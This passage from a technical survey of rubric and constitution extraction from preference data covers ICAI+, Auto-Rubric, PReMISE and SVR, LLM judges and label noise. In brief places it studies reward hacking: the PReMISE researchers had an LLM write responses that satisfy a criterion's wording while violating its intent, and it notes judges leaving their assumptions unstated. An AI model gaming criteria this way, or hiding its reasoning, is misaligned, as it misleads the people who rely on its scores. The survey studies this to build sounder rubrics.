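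Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied how judges handle such conflicts. They gave six open-weight models a table showing which response was better on each of five criteria. The instructions banned majority voting and allowed a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With reasoning switched off, the models handled every case without a conflict correctly, but they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and that response was always the one that was better on more criteria.

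Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors, leaving 2 in 9,720 judgements across three models. But reasoning did not stop a judge from filling in a missing rule. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the actual responses but no rule for trading one criterion against another, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of a conflict. In 119 of those 176, its answer left out the assumption it had used. When the instructions included the strict rule, it never picked a winner.

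Conflicts between principles aren't always common. Pan and colleagues also looked at HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rated responses on four criteria. In 78% of comparisons, one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so any sensible way of combining the criteria would rank it higher. A longer list leaves more room for conflict, and the constitutions in the 2026 study had 30 principles.

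### Rewriting principles instead of merging them

The same study introduces ICAI+, which changes how the algorithm finds principles. The numbers below are the settings used in most of the runs.

1. The discoverer proposes principles for single comparisons, as in the original algorithm.
2. The annotator applies each principle to a sample of up to 100 training comparisons.
3. The method drops weak principles before they reach the end of the sample. Once a principle has cast more than four votes, it needs an accuracy of at least 55%. After 50 comparisons, it also needs a coverage of at least 2%.
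4. If a principle's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer reads some comparisons where it voted correctly and some where it didn't, and writes a more precise version. The new version then goes through the same test.
5. The process continues until 50 principles have passed.

Early filtering saves money but also discards some good principles. A principle with a true accuracy of 65% has a 24% chance of getting two or fewer of its first five votes right, which is enough to eliminate it.

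The discoverer in ICAI+ can revise a principle after reading the comparisons on which it failed. Suppose "select the more concise response" is right 60% of the time, and most of its failures involve recipes or repairs. The discoverer can read those failures and add "unless the user needs step-by-step instructions". Merging can't revise a principle this way, because the original algorithm never changes a principle's wording, and the LLM that summarises clusters in GCAI doesn't see the comparisons on which their principles failed.

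The rewriting step also gives the LLM several related comparisons at once, as cluster-first methods try to do with embeddings. Here the comparisons are related by the principle that applies to them, so they needn't share a topic. Exceptions also allow a principle to depend on the request. Henneking and Beger had found that all three versions of the algorithm they tested lacked this ability.

Some exceptions change almost nothing. For example, one ICAI+ principle favours accurate, actionable instructions "unless correctness of the instructions is itself the primary focus", in which case it favours accuracy, which it already favoured. Still, majority votes of ten rewritten principles were, on average, significantly more accurate than majority votes of ten principles that had passed the filter without rewriting.

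An earlier refinement method, Iterative Interactive Inverse Constitutional AI, dates from 2024. Kostolansky and Manyika started from a seed constitution adapted from Anthropic's principles. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, they defined the utility of a principle $v$ as

$$U(v)=\delta(xv)-\delta(x),\qquad \delta(u)=P(y_c\mid u)-P(y_r\mid u).$$

Here $xv$ is the prompt with the principle added, and $P$ is the likelihood that a language model assigns to a response. When the existing principles aren't enough, the method combines two of them, has an LLM rephrase some, or prompts for new ones.

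In six runs with versions of Llama 2 7B, a seed principle was the best choice for only 10% to 20% of prompts, so the search usually found a principle that scored higher. But the method looks for the best principle for one comparison at a time, so a principle can score well by copying the chosen response. For a question about finding drug dealers on Facebook, the winning principle contained the chosen response word for word. ICAI+ would also test such a principle on other comparisons.

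### Accuracy and agreement in 18 set-ups

Clifford and colleagues used 128 test comparisons from AlpacaEval and 400 each from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They ran the experiments with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, they built a 30-principle constitution by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved the majority vote on the training data. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy in percent.

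| Executor | ICAI, training | ICAI+, training | ICAI, test | ICAI+, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 66.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 70.2 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 65.2 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| LightGBM | 68.8 | 70.4 | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| Decision tree | 63.2 | 67.2 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

(The abstract says 66% and 67% for the comparison between transparent executors and the judge, which doesn't match the test scores in the table.)

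ICAI+ helped majority vote more than the judge, with average gains of four points and one point. Majority vote improved in 16 of the 18 set-ups, and its average rose on all three datasets. The judge's gain came almost entirely from AlpacaEval, the smallest test set, where its average rose from 64.9% to 68.0%. Its average barely changed on Chatbot Arena and fell slightly on PRISM. In a paired comparison across the 18 set-ups, the standard error is about 0.9 points for majority vote's gain and about 0.6 for the judge's, so the judge's gain may be due to chance.

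Coverage probably explains much of the difference. The chosen ICAI principles applied to 17% of test comparisons on average, and the ICAI+ principles to 50%. With 30 principles, that is about five votes per comparison for ICAI and 15 for ICAI+, so one wrong vote is more likely to change the result for ICAI. The average accuracy of the ICAI principles also fell more on new data, from 71% in training to 60% on the test set, compared with a fall from 66% to 62% for ICAI+.

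Agreement between the judge and majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. Since there are only two labels, exactly one executor is right whenever they disagree. We can therefore use the agreement rates and test accuracies to calculate how often each was right in those cases.

| Out of 100 test comparisons | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and majority vote disagree | 26.6 | 21.6 |
| Only the judge is right | 15.2 | 11.3 |
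| Only majority vote is right | 11.4 | 10.3 |

With ICAI+, whatever the judge adds to the written principles changes about a fifth of the predictions, but it introduces errors nearly as often as it corrects them. Someone who wants to know why a response should win would get two different answers from the same constitution, with little reason to trust one over the other.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since an LLM judge can give different answers to the same question. The study has no figure for how often a judge gives the same answer when rerun with the same constitution, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

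The way the researchers selected the principles also made ICAI look more dependent on its executor. In 15 of the 18 set-ups, at least half of the chosen ICAI principles had a test coverage below 10%, so the researchers cannot have applied the original algorithm's coverage filter. Picking principles for their combined majority vote also overfitted the training data. In a separate comparison, majority vote scored 62.7% on the test data with the original ranking, by correct minus incorrect votes, and 61.5% with the new selection. The judge scored 64.1% with the original ranking, a lead of 1.4 points over majority vote, which is less than half of its lead in the main results.

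### Why small decision trees count badly

Decision trees check one principle at a time, so they suit rules with exceptions. Kingslin and colleagues also used them in Democratic ICAI. In the 2026 comparison, however, single trees had the lowest test accuracy of the five executors for both kinds of principle.

A decision tree needs many endpoints to reproduce a majority vote exactly. If 29 principles all vote, a majority takes 15 votes, so every path through the tree must include at least 15 questions. Those 15 votes can come from many different combinations of principles, which require separate paths. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of $d$ principles exactly, when $d$ is odd, which comes to 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority vote needs only 59, because the tree can check the principles in ranked order and stop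 at the first one that applies.

A tree with 16,384 endpoints would be unreadable and would overfit a training set of 520 or 800 comparisons. Researchers therefore keep trees small, which makes them more like priority rules. With ICAI+ principles, the decision tree agreed with priority vote on 95.5% of test comparisons and with majority vote on 83.7%. LightGBM, which can approximate a count by adding up many trees, agreed with majority vote on 89.9% and had the same test accuracy as the decision tree.

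LightGBM could have learned more complicated rules but did no better than counting, so either the votes contain little useful information about exceptions or there was too little data to learn them. This may not hold for creative writing, which Kingslin and colleagues studied.

### When another model reads the same principle

Majority vote makes the last step transparent, but an LLM still casts the votes. To find out how much the votes depend on the LLM, Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI and ten ICAI+ principles from each of the six models and had all six models use them. They measured how often two models agreed that a principle applied and, in those cases, how often the models chose the same response.

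| | Agree that it applies | Agree on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, ICAI principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Two models, ICAI+ principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| One model, run twice | 87.0% | 80.5% |

The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for ICAI, but its detailed tables give 73.0% for ICAI+ and 72.2% for ICAI. Either way, rewriting the principles barely changed how consistently different models read them.

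Agreement varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers call the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only about 66% of votes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with one another on about 79% of votes for ICAI principles and 80% for ICAI+. Those rates are close to the average model's agreement with itself. A constitution may therefore transfer quite well between capable models but badly to a small one, although the stronger models may also agree with themselves more often than average.

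The figure for a single model is itself low. The researchers set every model to temperature 0, at which an LLM always picks its most probable next word, so repeated answers should be nearly identical, but about one vote in five changed. At least part of the disagreement between models therefore comes from instability within each model.

People also apply the same criteria differently. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, in which four annotators rated each pair of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. When one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, they predicted that the person would prefer it overall. The prediction was wrong in 0.6% of cases when they used the person's own ratings, and in 28.8% of the same cases when they used the average ratings of the other three annotators. The criteria and the rule for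 combining them stayed the same, so all the additional errors came from differences between the annotators' ratings.

This is a problem for any constitution that describes a person's preferences, because an LLM votes in that person's place. A principle can describe exactly what someone cared about and still predict the wrong choice when the LLM judges helpfulness differently from that person.

### What the judge brings to the list

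A judge can score well with a poor constitution. On AlpacaEval, DeepSeek v3.1 produced a list of 30 ICAI principles, at least half of which applied to none of the test comparisons. With this list, majority vote matched 61.7% of the labels and the judge matched 68.0%. The judge may have used information from principles that the annotator considered irrelevant, but it may also have ignored most of the list and picked the response it would have chosen without it. The prompt allows this because it instructs the judge to pick the response that is "better overall" based on the principles, and it lacks the original judging prompt's instruction to choose at random when none of them applies.

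The most direct check would be to run the same judge without a constitution, but the main results of the 2026 study don't include this baseline. In the original experiments, GPT-4o matched 72.6% of AlpacaEval labels without a constitution. In the newer study, it matched 68.0% with ICAI+ principles. The studies used different test comparisons, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the list improved on the judge's own preferences.

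The lack of a baseline without a list also makes another result hard to interpret. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini produced very different constitutions. One includes principles about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the other includes advice on cash flow and more detailed cleaning steps. When each model judged with its own list, the two matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels. Clifford and colleagues conclude that quite different constitutions can fit the same data. But the lists may have had little effect if both models relied on similar preferences from their training. This would be more likely if each model also scored about 66% without a list.

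Majority vote adds no trade-offs or preferences of its own, so its 64.6% with ICAI+ is better evidence for the written principles than the judge's 65.5%. But applying a principle can also take judgement that isn't written down. One ICAI+ principle favours the response with the "most correct and complete essential information", unless too much detail obscures it. An LLM that votes on this has to decide what is correct, what is essential and how much detail is too much, which comes close to deciding which response is better. Thirty votes of this kind may resemble an LLM judge because each requires much the same judgement. This would explain why ICAI+ made the executors' results more similar without making different models interpret the principles more similarly.

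All the constitutions in this study came from bottom-up methods. We don't know whether principles from a cluster-first method would depend less on the executor, since Henneking and Beger tested theirs only with an LLM judge. In theory, clusters could help resolve conflicts between principles. If a method could assign a new comparison to a cluster, that cluster's principle would take precedence, and the constitution would come with its own executor. Kostolansky's clusters can't be used this way, because assigning a comparison to one of them requires the comparison's label.

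## Merging criteria into rubrics for training

A rubric is a set of criteria for scoring or ranking responses, and developers often use the scores as a reward in training. Since October 2025, several research groups have built rubrics from the bottom up, by having an LLM write criteria for single comparisons and then merging those criteria. A criterion serves much the same purpose as a principle in a constitution, but criteria used in training have to meet requirements that don't apply when the goal is only to describe a dataset. Judges with a rubric outperform judges without one by more than 20 points on one benchmark of hard cases, but by less than one point on ordinary preference datasets.

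### What training requires

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to get it. A judge decides whether response $y$ satisfies each criterion $j$, which gives a verdict $v_j$ of 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied criteria:

$$r(y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,v_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

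Duplicate criteria distort this score. Suppose a rubric has two criteria about brevity and one about admitting uncertainty, all with a weight of 1. A short answer with false confidence gets 2/3, and a long one that admits uncertainty gets 1/3. Training would push the model towards the first, even if people cared equally about both qualities. In a constitution meant to describe a dataset, a duplicate would mostly take up a place that another principle could fill.

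In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out three more problems with such rewards. Different sets of verdicts can produce the same reward, and a longer rubric needs more requests to the judge. Fixed points also don't reflect how well a criterion distinguishes between the model's current responses. If all of them satisfy a criterion, the model learns nothing from it, however well it describes what people want. The researchers replace the sum with a statistical model that estimates a response's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. This improved results on hard criteria in medicine and science by 2.8 to 5.6 points over a standard training method.

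The criteria also have to be stable, because a reward that changes when the judge is rerun is a poor training signal. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) ran the same judge five times with principles from the ICAI algorithm. At least one run disagreed with the majority in 37.8% of comparisons.

A model in training can learn to exploit a criterion's wording, which isn't a concern when the responses already exist. Roy and colleagues had an LLM write responses that would score at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion while violating its intent. For a criterion about basing claims on evidence, the response might include irrelevant citations. 46.4% of attempts succeeded against the criteria that PReMISE first produced. Rewriting the criteria, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward, lowered this to 36.0% and barely changed how often different judges agreed. Another LLM decided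 which attempts had succeeded, and in a small sample, human annotators confirmed only 73% of the successes it flagged.

### Auto-Rubric checks criteria one comparison at a time

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed Auto-Rubric in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. An LLM reads one comparison with its label and writes criteria that should rank the two responses correctly. A judge then ranks the responses using these criteria. If the ranking contradicts the label, the LLM gets feedback on the mistake and writes new criteria, up to ten times.

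The first attempts reproduced 86.1% of the human labels in HelpSteer3, and the revised criteria reproduced 95.8%. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%.

This check is easy to pass because it uses the comparison that the criteria came from. A criterion about mentioning Sahawiq, the hot sauce that troubled Henneking and Beger, would pass whenever only the chosen response mentioned it. Auto-Rubric doesn't test a criterion on any other comparison before deciding whether to keep it. ICAI tests its candidates on the whole dataset, although Xie and colleagues write that it "often lacks verification".

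### Selecting a varied core set

The next step reduces the pool of criteria to a core set. Xie and colleagues argue that k-means makes clusters compact but doesn't ensure that the selected criteria are diverse. They instead choose the set $R$, with at most $m$ criteria, that has the highest coding rate:

$$\max_{|R|\le m}\ \frac12\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E_R^{\top}E_R\right).$$

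The columns of $E_R$ are the embeddings of the criteria in $R$, so $E_R^{\top}E_R$ contains the dot product of every pair. The constant $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The rate grows with the volume that the embeddings span, and two embeddings that point in the same direction span very little volume. Checking every set would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the rate most.

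The table shows how this works for three invented criteria, assuming their embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

| Criteria in the set | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| brevity | 0.80 |
| brevity, uncertainty | 1.10 |
| brevity, uncertainty, brevity again | 1.07 |
| brevity, uncertainty, politeness | 1.27 |

Repeating brevity lowers the rate, so the algorithm would add politeness instead.

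Auto-Rubric processes ten comparisons at a time and stops when the gain stays below 0.002 for two batches. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 comparisons, with about 60 criteria. An LLM then organised these into five broad dimensions, each with several concrete checks. For example, one check under factual accuracy is whether the response flags uncertainty rather than guessing.

The formula produces diminishing gains even when criteria do not overlap, so the early stop does not by itself show what Xie and colleagues conclude from it, that a small set of criteria governs human preferences and the remaining data mostly repeats them. With embeddings of length 1 and natural logarithms, the rate cannot exceed 2, and a 61st criterion would add only about 0.001 even if it had nothing in common with the other 60. Repetition probably also contributed, because the gain turned negative in the sixth batch,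 which requires some overlap between criteria.

The formula also uses no labels and doesn't account for how many comparisons support a criterion, so fifty comparisons decided by brevity count no more than one. An odd criterion about a particular food could enter the set early because its embedding is unlike the others. When Roy and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric on UltraFeedback, its 20 criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average. They apparently tested the criteria before an LLM grouped them into dimensions. The five finished dimensions from HelpSteer3 each favoured one response in 72% to 98% of test comparisons, so much of the rubric's generality may come from that final grouping step.

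### Auto-Rubric's scores

Xie and colleagues tested the rubric on four benchmarks covering chat, reasoning, coding and safety. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B as the judge. The last row shows a reward model that its developers built on the same LLM and trained on 26 million comparisons.

| Method | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
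| Judge without a rubric | 92.9 | 74.4 | 86.9 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| Judge with ICAI | 93.1 | 79.7 | 88.2 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| Judge with Auto-Rubric | 93.5 | 80.9 | 88.3 | 75.7 | 84.6 |
| Skywork reward model | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 82.0 |

The paper mainly claims that 70 comparisons were enough to beat the reward model. But the judge without a rubric nearly matched the reward model's average, so most of the ability came from the LLM's earlier training. On three of the benchmarks, the judge also took a majority vote over five or ten answers. Another Skywork model of similar size averaged 90.9, higher than every judge with a rubric in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 88.9.

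Auto-Rubric beat the judge without a rubric for all six LLMs tested, by 1.6 to 4.0 points on average. It led ICAI by only about one point across the six, and ICAI was ahead with Qwen3 14B. With Qwen3 32B, Auto-Rubric led ICAI by 2.7 points, but nearly all of that came from JudgeBench, where ICAI scored lower than the judge without a rubric. On the other three benchmarks, the two methods were less than a point apart.

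Xie and colleagues also changed one step at a time, using Qwen3 32B as the judge.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| First attempt at each criterion, no revision | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| Revision without checking the label | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Random core set | 79.1 | 86.8 |
| Core set as a flat list | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| Full method | 82.3 | 88.1 |

A random core set kept about half of the total gain, and choosing by coding rate added the other half. That difference is unlikely to be due to which comparisons were sampled, because five complete runs on different samples had standard deviations of only 0.35 and 0.22 points. The experiment didn't include a k-means version, so it doesn't show that coding rate selects better criteria than clustering does.

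Xie and colleagues also had a judge use the rubric to label pairs of responses to real user prompts, then trained Qwen2.5 7B on the labels with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures win rates against a fixed opponent, the model's win rate rose from 51.3% to 54.2%. Training on labels from a Skywork reward model gave a slightly higher win rate, 55.1%. After a correction for style, including length, the win rate was 57.0% with the rubric's labels and 50.3% with Skywork's. This suggests that the rubric's labels did less to teach the model to write long answers. But the comparison results came from another paper, and Xie and colleagues did not train a model on labels from the same judge without the rubric.

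### Criteria that separate responses without predicting the choice

PReMISE starts with 1,000 comparisons. For each one, an LLM lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses differ and scores both responses on every criterion. The method then embeds and clusters the criteria. Before any criteria are merged, an LLM splits each cluster into groups that measure the same quality. Two criteria belong together only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Accuracy about biology and accuracy about SQL therefore stay separate, although their wording is similar.

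The LLM writes a new description for each group of at most five criteria, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. On UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 criteria to 711. Only 40 of the 711 combined at least ten original criteria. The method picked 20 of those 40 by balancing how often each criterion had come up against how different it was from the rest.

A criterion that comes up often is one on which responses often differ, but people may not care about the difference. *RubricOpt* (2026), which alternates between training a model under a rubric and revising the rubric, keeps the two questions apart. It defines the contrast on criterion $k$ as

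$$\Delta z_k=z_k(x,y^+)-z_k(x,y^-),$$

where $z_k$ is a response's score on the criterion, $x$ the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. A criterion discriminates between responses if $\Delta z_k$ is often different from zero. It predicts preferences if $\Delta z_k$ is usually positive.

Roy and colleagues give length as an example. Suppose the two responses differ in length in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and the longer one wins 475 times. They differ in admitting uncertainty in only 100, and the one that admits more uncertainty wins 80 times. Length would come up far more often in the first step of PReMISE, but it predicts the labels no better than chance. As a training criterion, it would make responses longer without making people like them more. The ICAI algorithm would have ranked length below uncertainty, because subtracting incorrect votes from correct ones gives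 0 for length and 60 for uncertainty.

In a later step, PReMISE keeps a criterion only if the chosen response scores higher in a large enough share of the comparisons where the criterion applies. Unlike ICAI+, it drops the other criteria without trying to reword them. The table shows the percentage of held-out labels that two judges matched, averaged over four datasets.

| Rubric | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 |
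|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| PReMISE before this selection | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| PReMISE after this selection | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| ICAI | 67.4 | 69.9 |

Selecting criteria raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% across three judges and two prompt formats, which is the paper's main result on predicting preferences. Most of the gain for two of the judges came from reversing a loss, because the unselected criteria had made them less accurate than having no rubric. With the selected criteria, these judges beat having no rubric by only 0.8 and 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The third judge, Qwen3 32B, did worse with the selected criteria than with no rubric.

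Much of the improvement also came from UltraFeedback, where selection added 9.3 points with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 on the other three datasets. Few of Auto-Rubric's narrow criteria applied to any given prompt, yet they did about as well as the selected ones, which again suggests that the judges relied largely on their own preferences.

### Selecting criteria by margin

*Support Vector Rubrics* (SVR; Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects criteria by how well they jointly separate chosen from rejected responses. An LLM reads each comparison and proposes two to six criteria that the chosen response satisfies better than the rejected one. SVR then pools the criteria from all comparisons and removes any worded almost the same as another.

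For every criterion $i$, a judge compares responses $a$ and $b$ and produces a value $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if $a$ is better. The margin between the responses is

$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the same for all prompts, while $\alpha_i(x)$ depends on the prompt and is zero for most criteria. The bank can therefore contain rules that matter only for coding questions.

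SVR fits both sets of weights to make the margin positive when $a$ is the chosen response. A criterion that favours the rejected response half the time should end up with little weight. Suppose brevity has a combined weight of 0.6 and clear structure has 0.2. If the chosen response is clearly better on brevity and clearly worse on structure, the margin is $0.6\times1.25-0.2\times1.25=0.5$, which is positive, so the prediction is correct.

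After each round of fitting, SVR selects comparisons with a margin of 0.2 or less. An LLM writes more criteria for these and generates plausible but inferior responses as extra test cases. Pruning then removes duplicates and criteria that contribute little. Three rounds on about 36,600 comparisons from HelpSteer3 produced a bank of 1,024 criteria. The judge uses six of them for each prompt.

On RubricBench, a set of 1,147 comparisons chosen because superficial features often mislead judges, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 55.2% without criteria and 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself. With SVR it scored 82.8%, close to the 83.1% it scored with criteria that people had written for each prompt. The bank also worked for four other judges without retraining. On three ordinary benchmarks, however, the judge averaged 87.2% with SVR and 87.0% without criteria.

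| Change to SVR | RubricBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8 |
| No penalty for selecting similar criteria | 81.1 |
| Each response scored separately | 79.7 |
| Criteria that describe a good response, instead of the difference between two | 73.5 |
| Equal weights for the six selected criteria | 64.3 |

The penalty for similar criteria, the closest thing to a test of merging, added only 1.7 points, while the learned weights added 18.5. In a separate test, the most important criterion for each prompt reached 81.5% by itself. The other five criteria therefore add little when weighted suitably, and do a lot of harm when they count as much as the first.

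The human-written criteria and SVR were right about different cases, with only one of the two right in 27% of comparisons. SVR had no criterion for whether a response had done the task. When a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, SVR ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten text. A model trained on this rubric might learn to give well-formatted advice instead of doing what people asked. Sun and colleagues did not train a model with SVR, so it is unknown whether this would happen.

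### Scoring responses separately or side by side

SVR lost three points when the judge scored each response separately. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop for human preferences between pieces of code. They had an LLM write criteria for each comparison, split the broad ones and filter out overlaps. The judge matched at most 55.0% of the labels, which included ties, when it decided separately whether each response satisfied each criterion, and 61.8% when it compared the responses side by side on each criterion. Without any criteria, it matched 60.4%.

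Both cases used the same procedure for writing criteria, though Li and colleagues don't show that the resulting criteria were identical. The gap probably arises because separate yes-or-no answers lose information. Two programs that handle invalid input both get a yes, even if one does it much better. Giving the separate answers to an LLM for the final decision, instead of adding them up, did not close the gap. So a rubric's accuracy on preference data depends on both its criteria and how the judge applies them.

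Side-by-side judging is prone to position bias. Before correction, the response shown first won 44.4% of the verdicts on single criteria and the second won 31.5%. Li and colleagues repeated each comparison with the order swapped and discarded verdicts that changed, which made the two shares nearly equal. With this filter and written guidance about what people tend to value, accuracy rose to 66.3%.

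For reinforcement learning, separate scores are still more convenient. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that they can be turned into a preference between two responses, while a preference doesn't show which criteria each response satisfied. Comparing every pair of responses also takes more verdicts. If a model writes eight responses to a prompt, scoring them on six criteria takes 48 verdicts, but comparing every pair on those criteria takes 168, or 336 if each pair is judged in both orders. DPO avoids most of these comparisons because it needs only a label for each pair, which a judge can produce by comparing the two responses side by side.

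## How labelling errors affect each order

If a quarter of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a bottom-up method bases roughly a quarter of its principles on wrong labels and has to filter them out later. In a cluster-first method, correct labels can outvote some of the wrong ones before an LLM writes anything, as long as the comparisons in a cluster share a reason. Nobody seems to have tested this by flipping a share of the labels and then extracting principles. A simplified model, in which every label has the same independent chance of being wrong, gives a rough idea of how large these effects are.

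### Three kinds of noise

In the first of the six invented comparisons, two sentences about pruning roses beat a full page. Suppose the label had favoured the page instead. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, making the label an error, or may prefer thorough answers, so that the label is correct but reflects a different principle from everyone else's. An LLM would explain the label equally well in both cases, perhaps with "select the more thorough response". It would also find a reason for a label that came from a coin flip. Even when the label is correct, the LLM can choose the wrong reason, as in the flurk comparison.

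*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for mistakes with causes such as inattention or unclear guidelines. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as a signal that researchers should keep.

Much of the disagreement in preference data is of this second type. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined samples of comparisons on which annotators had disagreed. In its HelpSteer2 sample, differences in length contributed to 44% of cases, formatting to 32% and an unclear prompt to 22%, and a case could have several causes. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or not minded, contributed to 24%. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53, and an annotator could choose either without making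 an error.

### How often annotators agree

Suppose two annotators each make independent errors at rate $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $(1-e)^2+e^2$. The last column of the table gives the error rate this formula implies for each agreement rate, with a small adjustment for AlpacaFarm, where agreement is measured against a majority vote.

| Data | Who was compared | Agreement | Implied error rate |
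|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% | 25% |
| AlpacaFarm | one crowdworker and the majority of three others | 66% | 26% |
| InstructGPT | the labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% | 16% |

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the hh-rlhf figure and calls the agreement poor. AlpacaEval's human labels come from the evaluation set of *AlpacaFarm* (2023), according to the toolkit's documentation, *alpaca eval*. In the simplified model, the majority of four labels that Findeis and colleagues used would be wrong about 17% of the time instead of 26%. The figure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

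These error rates count every difference in taste as a mistake, so they are probably too high. Separate evidence supports this for hh-rlhf. If 25% of its labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model could not predict them with an AUC above 0.75, but the reward model of Movva and colleagues reached 0.789. Crowdworkers may have shared habits that the researchers did not, or they may have made their errors mainly on close calls. Anthropic also left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which should have made the remaining labels more reliable.

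*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, while *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says preference datasets may contain over 20% noisy labels. An error rate of 25% is therefore a fairly pessimistic assumption.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement between annotators as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises a disagreement of four points 16 times as much as a disagreement of one and can't be converted into a percentage of matching labels. The first helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.465. Clearer guidelines, checks on annotators and keeping only the three ratings closest to one another raised it to 0.706, and removing the comparisons with the most disagreement raised it to 0.791. The team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations in the process.

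Zhang and colleagues put the discarded annotations back and calculated which response each annotator preferred. The kappa for these preferences was 0.389, and annotators disagreed about the better response in 24% of comparisons. By contrast, *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists a kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset that GCAI used. A published dataset can therefore show high agreement either because annotators agreed or because somebody removed the cases where they disagreed.

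### What wrong labels do to a principle's score

A principle with true accuracy $a$ matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong. Its apparent accuracy is therefore

$$a'=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+a(1-2e).$$

*ROPO* (2024) describes random flips of this kind as the standard assumption in research on noisy labels.

| True accuracy | No errors | 10% errors | 25% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
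| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 70% | 58% |

Labelling errors pull every principle's agreement with the labels towards 50% without changing the principles' expected order. The ICAI algorithm's ranking score is multiplied by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the error rate, so it halves when 25% of labels are wrong. At that rate, it would take four to five times as many comparisons to distinguish, with the same confidence, a principle that agrees with 70% of the correct labels from a useless one.

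The LLM that casts the votes also makes errors. In tests by Clifford and colleagues, models repeated their own votes 80.5% of the time, which would correspond to an error rate of about 11% per vote. Combined with 25% wrong labels, this error rate would make a 70% principle look like a 58% one.

Errors in the test labels also limit how well a constitution can score. With 25% of them wrong, a perfect constitution would match only 75%. One can solve the formula for $a$ to correct for this:

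$$a=\frac{a'-e}{1-2e}.$$

Improved 2, the cluster-first method of Henneking and Beger, matched 60.75% of labels on hh-rlhf. That would correspond to a true accuracy of 68% if one label in five is wrong and 72% if one in four is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a similar correction for DPO. Both corrections divide by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Neither works when $e$ is one half, because the labels then contain no information.

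Flipping every label means $e=1$, so the formula gives $a'=1-a$ and the pattern is reversed but just as clear. The flipped AlpacaEval labels of Findeis and colleagues therefore don't test how well an algorithm copes with errors.

### Experiments with reward models

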